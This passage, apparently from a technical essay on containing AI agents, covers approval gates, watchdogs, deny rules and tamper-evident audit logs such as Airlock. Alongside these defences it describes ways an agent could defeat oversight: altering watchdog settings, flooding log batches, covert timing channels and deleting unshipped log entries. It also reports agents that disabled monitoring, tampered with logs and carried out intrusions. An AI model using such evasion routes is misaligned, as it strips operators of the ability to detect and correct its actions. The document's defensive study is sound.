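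The developer still has to classify the actions correctly. If the developer flags both the refund and the message, the gate holds both, and the operator can reject both. If the developer flags only the refund, the gate releases the message at once, because the procedure doesn't check whether another action in the run is waiting.

With the gate in place, no action leaked in the same 1,200 runs. Khan also planted a refund instruction in a support ticket. Across four models, 121 of 400 runs combined the refund with other actions. In every one of those runs, LangGraph without the gate carried out the refund during the pause, and the gate held it. In a separate test, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes an agent submitted, with a typical delay of about a millisecond each.

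Khan proved that the gate's rules hold in a mathematical model and compared that model with the real program over 12 million random operations, without finding a difference. Earlier random tests had exposed a bug that let an agent get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval flag. A later approval would then release the action a second time. Khan fixed the bug, but all of the tests and proofs are Khan's own work.

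The gate fails closed when it is not running. In one test Khan never started the gate, and in another Khan killed it mid-session. Both times, the action the agent then attempted did not run. After a restart, the gate refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash, because it recovers its record of released actions from a saved file. If the file is damaged anywhere except in its last entry, the gate will not start until the operator repairs the file, since it might otherwise lose the record of a cancellation.

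A harder problem arises when a developer forgets to add the extra code to a tool, because its actions then bypass the gate undetected. To prevent this, Khan has the operating-system kernel block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else, which alerts the developer to the gap. Files and memory shared with other programs need further restrictions. A test program got data out through all three channels Khan tried when these restrictions were absent, and through none when they were in place.

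### A watchdog that can only reject

SoundGate can hold an action forever if nobody approves or rejects it, so Khan added a watchdog, a separate program that rejects any action held for longer than a set time. In the test, the limit was half a second. The watchdog rejected an action that nobody had decided on, and neither resubmitting the action nor approving it late reversed the rejection. An action approved in time ran normally, and the watchdog's later rejection of it had no effect.

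Adding the watchdog required no new safety proof. Let B be the set of all sequences of events that can occur when anyone may send the gate any decision at any time. Khan had already proved that the gate's rules hold in every sequence in B. The watchdog only sends certain decisions at certain times, so the set W of sequences that can occur with a watchdog is part of B:

W ⊆ B.

Whatever is true of every sequence in B is also true of every sequence in W.

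The proof shows only that the gate follows the decisions it receives, so it would also hold for a watchdog that approved everything after half a second. The actual watchdog is safe to add because it sends only rejections. If it malfunctions, it may block work that a human would have approved, but it cannot release anything. Likewise, a pure deny rule under deny-overrides can block actions but cannot release them.

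If the watchdog crashes, its rejection never arrives and the action stays on hold. Nothing unsafe runs, but the agent may wait indefinitely, as it would without a watchdog. If the time limit is too short, the operator may answer after the watchdog has already rejected the action. Because a rejection is final, the operator can no longer approve the action, and the agent has to submit it again as a new one.

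As Khan describes it, the gate uses the same secret key to authenticate approvals and rejections. The watchdog's code can only reject, but the gate does not enforce that limit, so anyone who took over the watchdog could use its key to sign approvals. Giving the watchdog a separate key that the gate accepts only for rejections would prevent this.

### How deny rules and watchdogs depend on each other

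The watchdog therefore belongs in the protected core, along with its key and its settings, which matter as much as its code. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents work on research problems, lets agents change the interval of their own heartbeats. That is harmless there because the heartbeats only prompt an agent to reflect on its work. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* has each agent declare its own interval when it registers, which is reasonable for status reports.

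In a safety watchdog, the same freedom would be dangerous. If an agent could change the kernel's heartbeat interval from 5 seconds to an hour, and the watchdog adjusted its deadline to match, up to 21,602 actions could pass through a fail-open gate instead of 32. The watchdog would keep running and report no fault. A hard deny rule against writing to the watchdog's settings prevents this.

The deny rule depends on the watchdog in turn, because only the watchdog detects that the rule's enforcer has died. But after the enforcer dies, nothing protects the watchdog until the halt. If the gate fails open, one of the 32 actions could be a command that stops the watchdog, which would prevent the halt.

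Failing closed removes the gap for every action that must pass the gate. For actions that might bypass it, the operator can run the watchdog under an account that the agent cannot control, or on another machine. For the same reason, the kernel and the watchdog should both be running before the agent starts.

### Who watches the watchdog

A second watchdog could check the first, but the second would need checking too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* calls for a watchdog on its own monitoring layer but leaves it to future work. Even a running monitor may miss many violations; the paper's monitors missed 38.7% of those in its tests.

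The chain can end with a watchdog whose signal the agent needs to keep running. If all the coordinators in the lease design fail, no node receives a new lease and every node stops without anyone having to notice, though someone must notice before work can resume. If a monitor has to send a command to halt the agent, the agent keeps running when the monitor fails. Operators who use such a monitor can add a lease that the monitor must renew.

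Running extra copies reduces these false halts. Khan ran SoundGate as three copies that agree on each decision, then killed the leading one. Another copy took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused to repeat an earlier action. This was a single trial, and all three copies run the same code, so one bug could affect them all.

A watchdog is more independent when it runs on separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, cites Sentry, an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary, but the paper does not test this claim.

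Even a perfectly reliable heartbeat shows only that a program is running. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that the standard health checks for cloud software restart a program that does not respond, but cannot detect a wrong reply. Similarly, in *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a system for managing deployed agents, heartbeats establish that a host program has reported recently, but judging a control requires the records of what it authorised.

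A kernel that has begun to approve everything would still send its heartbeats on time. The operator can catch this by having the watchdog regularly submit two test requests, one that the kernel must refuse and one that it must permit. The second request catches a kernel that refuses everything. Both should be harmless if the kernel gets them wrong. The first could be a write to a dummy file on the protected list.

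### Detection delays in 2026

These watchdogs detect a dead process within seconds or minutes, but finding out that a working agent has done something forbidden can take much longer. On July 20, OpenAI traced the July 11 to 13 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents. In August, it learned of access to an Australian government portal on June 18. It also stopped a training run after a filter failed on September 20, the Press Trust of India reported.

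The first delay was a week from the end of the attack, and the second was more than six weeks. A halt this late cannot prevent the original action. The operator can only limit further damage and work out what the agents did, which requires records the agents could not change.

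## Airlock: keeping the audit log intact

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) reports that audits after recent sandbox escapes found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The Airlock system runs the agent in one virtual machine, writes the audit log in another, and copies the log to a service outside both.

If an operator finds that the grader has changed, the audit log should show whether the kernel allowed it, which policy was in force, and who requested the change. If the kernel allowed a write that its policy forbids, it has a bug or somebody has taken it over.

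The log should also record refused attempts. An agent that tried forty times to overwrite the grader and failed each time has done no damage, but the operator would want to know before giving it more access.

The component that enforces the rules has to write these entries, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. The log file also belongs in the protected core. But if the deny rule guarding the file fails, the agent can edit the evidence of that failure. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable, though it can't prevent it.

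### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, its digest. Changing one letter of the text changes the digest completely, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same digest. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the earlier ones. Let H be the hash function, e₁ to e₈ the entries of a short log, and C₀ a fixed starting value. Then

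Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Suppose e₃ records that the kernel refused a write to the grader. If the agent rewrites e₃, C₃ and every later value up to C₈ change. An operator who kept a copy of C₈ can recompute the chain and find the mismatch.

The copy is essential. An agent that can rewrite e₃ can also recompute C₃ to C₈, and the altered log will then be consistent with itself. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody keeps a digest where the agent can't change it, and that digest covers only the entries that existed at the time:

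| Change to the log | Operator's latest digest is C₅ | Operator's latest digest is C₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite entry 3 | Detectable | Detectable |
| Rewrite entry 7 | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Delete entries 4 to 8 | Detectable | Detectable |
| Delete entries 6 to 8 | Not detectable | Detectable |

In the last row, the agent leaves a log of five entries whose digest is C₅. The operator would find the same log if nothing had happened since entry 5, so only someone with a newer digest can tell that entries are missing.

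### A key that changes after every entry

A machine that rarely contacts the operator can't hand over a digest after each entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this with a secret key that changes all the time. The logging machine and a trusted machine share the first key, A₁. For each entry j, the logging machine does the following:

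1. It computes the chain value Cⱼ.
2. It uses the key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for Cⱼ, which nobody without that key can produce.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 8 finds only A₉. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge replacements for the first eight entries. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₁ and check every code. Entry j's encryption key also comes from Aⱼ, so the attacker can't see which actions the old entries record.

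If the attacker deletes entries 6 to 8, the remaining five still have valid codes. But the attacker can't write a new entry 6 or a proper closing entry in its place, because both would need A₆. The trusted machine will therefore detect the deletion when the log is due to continue or close.

From entry 9 onwards, the attacker can write anything and give it a valid code. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. They add that cryptography can't prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a record that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If a reliable connection is always available, they recommend sending each entry to the trusted machine immediately.

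### Proving one entry with three hashes

Checking a chain takes a lot of data. To check entry 3 against C₈, the operator also needs the five entries after it. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs so that the operator needs far fewer. Let h(3) be the hash of entry 3, and let h(1–2) be the hash that covers entries 1 and 2. For eight entries, the tree has four levels:

- h(1), h(2) and so on to h(8), one for each entry
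- h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8), where for example h(1–2) = H(h(1), h(2))
- h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4)) and h(5–8) = H(h(5–6), h(7–8))
- the root, h(1–8) = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

The operator keeps only the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the logging machine supplies the entry and three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The operator then works up the tree:

1. Compute h(3) from the entry.
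2. Combine h(3) with h(4) to get h(3–4).
3. Combine h(1–2) with h(3–4) to get h(1–4).
4. Combine h(1–4) with h(5–8) and compare the result with the root.

If anybody has altered the entry, h(3) changes and the final result does not match. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a prototype that proved an entry in a log that size with 3 kilobytes of data. They estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes for the same proof.

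### Proving that a log has only grown

The root changes with every new entry, so the operator also has to check that a newer root continues the same log. Crosby and Wallach solved this by leaving the unused places in the tree empty. Suppose the operator has a root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The logging machine supplies the five hashes h(1–2), h(3), h(4), h(5–6) and h(7).

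The operator first computes a root as if places 4 to 8 were empty, which should match the old root. The operator then computes a second root from all five hashes, leaving only place 8 empty, which should match the new one. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both logs, although the operator has not read any of them. If an agent had cut the log back to two entries and written five new ones, it could not supply hashes that fit both roots.

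Somebody still has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. They also warn that a dishonest logging machine could show different versions to different auditors, so auditors have to compare the roots they receive. Certificate Transparency's public logs of website certificates use these trees, as Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?*

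### Two virtual machines

Airlock combines these techniques with a gate that the agent can't avoid. It uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. The agent runs in the first machine, along with its tools and any agents it starts, and that machine has no disk or network connection of its own. All its file requests and connections go through shared memory to the second machine, which checks them against the user's policy, carries out the permitted ones and logs them.

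The real passwords and access keys stay on the second machine. The agent has fake ones, which Airlock replaces with the real ones in requests to approved addresses. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would have no usable credentials.

Unlike Hempel and colleagues, whose monitor relies on the host, Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the host may be working with the agent. They trust the processor, its firmware (parts of which they modified) and everything in the second machine, including a complete Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base is large by Anderson's standard. But the agent can reach the second machine only through one device for files and one for connections, which limits where an attack could start.

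### From a file request to the outside ledger

Suppose the agent tries to delete the grader. Airlock handles the request as follows:

1. The second machine compares the request with the policy, refuses it, and queues a record of the refusal.
2. A logging program numbers the record and adds it to a hash chain.
3. Every two seconds, the program builds a Merkle tree over the new records. It sends the root, the latest chain value and as many records as fit into 8 kilobytes to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
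4. The ledger returns a signed receipt.

Permitted file requests go through the same steps without waiting for the ledger. For a new encrypted web connection, the program sends the record immediately but opens the connection only when the receipt arrives, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine.

The log contains a fingerprint of every policy that Airlock loads, so an investigator can match each decision to the policy in force. It also records the connections the agent opens and the traffic that leaves the second machine, which lets an investigator compare the two. Airlock records each file creation, renaming and deletion individually, but condenses reads and writes into one record per open file.

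While the agent is idle, the program writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds. Otherwise an idle agent's log would look the same as one that somebody had switched off.

An outsider also needs to know which software wrote the log. When the second machine starts, its firmware signs a statement that identifies the machine's software, ledger key and current start-up. This statement is the first record in the chain. A forger could copy it to the top of a false log, but the entries below it would have a different key or belong to a different start-up.

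### Before and after a break-in

Suppose the ledger accepts its last entry at 12:00:04, and the agent breaks into the second machine at 12:00:05. The agent then controls the gate, the local log and the key for the ledger, but it can't change entries already in the ledger. If it alters the local copies of older records, they will no longer match the roots in the ledger.

The agent can destroy the records from the last second, because they exist only on the machine it controls. These could include records of file requests, unencrypted web requests and internet address lookups, but not of new encrypted connections, which have to wait for a receipt. Abdollahi and colleagues estimate that a few seconds of records could be lost with the usual delays.

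Any entry logged after the break-in may be false, because the agent has the key and can send the ledger invented entries that look just like real ones. An investigator who doesn't know when the break-in happened can't tell from the log alone where the reliable part ends. The request that started the break-in may also be among the missing records.

The 8-kilobyte limit creates another gap. When a batch has too many records to fit, the ledger receives the root and a count of the omitted records, but not their contents. An agent that planned to break in could first create thousands of files to fill the batch, and then do what it wanted to hide. If it later deleted the local log, the ledger would still show how many records had existed, but perhaps not what the record of the hidden action contained. Operators could reduce this risk by sending smaller batches during bursts or by keeping full copies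 in a second place.

### What Airlock costs

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a small development board that imitates them in software. An agent performed 12 tasks from a benchmark for personal assistants, six times in each of three configurations:

| Configuration | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and supervisor in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
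| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds |

Most of the delay the ledger adds comes from waiting for receipts. Each new encrypted connection took an extra 259 milliseconds on average, and a task opened an average of 14.6 connections, mostly to call the model, for a total of about 3.8 seconds. Logging file requests added only 0.07 seconds per task, and 0.16 seconds in the heaviest task, which made 236,000 requests.

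Total time rose only slightly, partly because the agent spends over 70% of it waiting for its model. Local work alone took 33% longer, even without the ledger. Bulk transfers between the two machines ran 51 to 70% slower than between two programs in a single machine, and small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. An agent that moves large amounts of data would therefore slow down more than the agent did in these tasks.

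The figures do not measure security. Abdollahi and colleagues argue from the design that a compromised agent can't alter the log, but they don't report trying to break in. Four of the eight researchers work for Microsoft, which runs the ledger. The prototype has not yet been shown to work on real hardware.

### How other systems log

In the Unfireable Safety Kernel's log, the kernel signs every entry and the operator signs the chain with a separate key. To check the kernel, an outsider can apply the policy to a logged request and compare the result with the verdict the kernel signed. Dobrin and Chmiel report 18 tests of the log, including tests that delete its latest entries. They do not say how often the operator signs, and entries added since the operator last signed would have only the kernel's signature.

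In their description, every allowed action adds an entry to the log, but they mention no entries for refusals. From such a log, an operator could detect a kernel that approves too much, but not an agent that keeps testing the rules. In the containment test, the adversarial agent itself recorded the verdicts. That is acceptable in an experiment whose developers built the agent, but in ordinary use the operator would be relying on the agent to report its own failed attempts.

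*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls and logs each one in a hash chain, whether it allows or denies the call. Each entry records the tool's name, the arguments, the verdict, the reason and the result of each check. The operator can search these entries for repeated attempts on the same target. As with any hash chain, a digest has to be kept where the monitor can't change it, or someone who takes over the monitor can rebuild the chain undetected.

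Airlock records every refused file request, but an investigator may have to infer a refused connection from a request with no matching outgoing traffic.

ContractWarden's decisions don't depend on its log, so a flood of events can't turn a refusal into a permission. Its programs in the Linux kernel write events to a 256-kilobyte buffer, and another program reads them. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, the buffer fills up and ContractWarden counts the events it has to drop. The count would show an operator that events are missing, but not which ones. Cui and colleagues found no dropped events in any of their tests, but they didn't deliberately try to overload the buffer.

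### When the log cannot be written

A disk can fill up, a ledger can become unreachable and a buffer can overflow. Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine has enough storage, but an agent can produce a lot of entries. If each of the 236,000 file requests in the heaviest Airlock task had its own 200-byte record, one run would take up about 47 megabytes, and some 210 runs would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. An agent trying to fill the disk could do it faster.

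The system then has to stop working or work without a complete record. The Linux audit system, which records selected events in the operating-system kernel, leaves this decision to the administrator. A failure setting determines what happens when Linux loses an audit record, for instance because the queue is full:

- 0: Linux carries on silently.
- 1: Linux prints a warning and carries on. This is the default.
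- 2: Linux deliberately crashes the whole machine.

A separate setting controls what the audit program does when the disk is full. Among other options, the administrator can have it stop writing records or shut the machine down.

If the machine stops when its log is full, anyone who can fill the log can halt everyone's work, and the operator may have to repair the machine from outside. If it keeps running, an agent can fill the log and then act without leaving a record. Stopping makes sense on a machine that runs only the agent, where a halt means losing some work. On a machine that also controls a hospital's equipment, a crash could do more harm than a gap in the log.

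Hard deny rules still work when the disk is full, because the kernel can refuse a write to the grader without recording the refusal. The operator loses only the evidence of the attempt. The decision is harder for permitted actions, because the kernel would have to refuse them when it could not record them to keep the log complete.

Airlock makes this decision separately for different kinds of action. If the ledger is unreachable, the agent can't open new encrypted connections, but it can still work with files. It would soon stop anyway, because it normally needs such connections to reach its model. The host could cause this outage by cutting the connection to the ledger, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

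An operator can also make the log less likely to fill up. Giving the log its own disk keeps the agent's ordinary files from using up the space, and an alarm can go off well before the disk is full. Combining repeated refusals into one entry with a count also helps, because an agent that tries the same forbidden write a million times then adds almost nothing to the log.

### When the deny rule fails first

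The deny rule and the log depend on each other. The rule stops the agent from editing the log, and the operator uses the log to find out whether the rule has failed. If a bug let the agent write to protected files, the agent could change the grader and then delete the log entry that recorded the change. An operator who checked the log would find no sign of the change or the deletion.

An outside copy solves this problem for older entries because it doesn't depend on the deny rule. Once the entry about the grader has reached the ledger, the agent can't remove it. To hide an entry, the agent has to act before the next batch goes out, which in Airlock leaves about two seconds, plus a fifth of a second for the ledger to reply. At two actions a second, the agent could hide about four actions, though a program that works with files can make thousands of requests in the same time.

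The operator can close this gap for the most important actions by making them wait for a receipt, as Airlock does for encrypted connections. Permitted writes to the protected core would be good candidates because they are rare, and a quarter-second delay would hardly matter to an operator who has just signed a change. If a bug lets a write past the gate, that write might not wait for the receipt either, so the operator should still check the protected files directly.

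Someone also has to read the outside copy. OpenAI took more than six weeks to learn of one of its agents' intrusions in 2026, and an intact log would not by itself have shortened that delay. A program can do much of the reading. It can check each new root against the previous one, recompute the verdicts from the policy, and alert the operator when heartbeats stop or refusals suddenly increase. This program should run where the agent can't change it, for the same reasons a watchdog should.

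### Harm that a complete log does not reveal

A gate can record only the actions that reach it. If an agent changes the grader through a path the gate doesn't cover, the log will be intact but won't show the change. The operator can look for such cases by keeping a fingerprint of each protected file. If the grader's fingerprint has changed and the log shows no permitted write to the grader, the agent or someone else has bypassed the gate.

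Other routes leave nothing in the log to compare. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with the host could pass information through the values or timing of its requests to the virtual hardware, some of which the host still handles. Airlock does not log these requests because they are not file or network operations. It also does not record the calculations the agent makes inside its own machine.

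A logged action can also be harmful without looking suspicious. Airlock records the destination of a connection but not what the agent sends. In the log, uploading customer records to an approved storage service would look like uploading test results there. Recording the contents would help an investigator, but the log would then hold copies of the secrets the rules are meant to protect.

The log also can't show that a rule is wrong. In the Infinity Machine's reversed scoring, no agent had touched the scorer, so even a perfect record of writes to it would have been empty. If an operator forgets to list a file as protected, the log will record writes to it as permitted. Because Airlock also records each policy, an investigator can at least find out when the mistake began and which actions it allowed.
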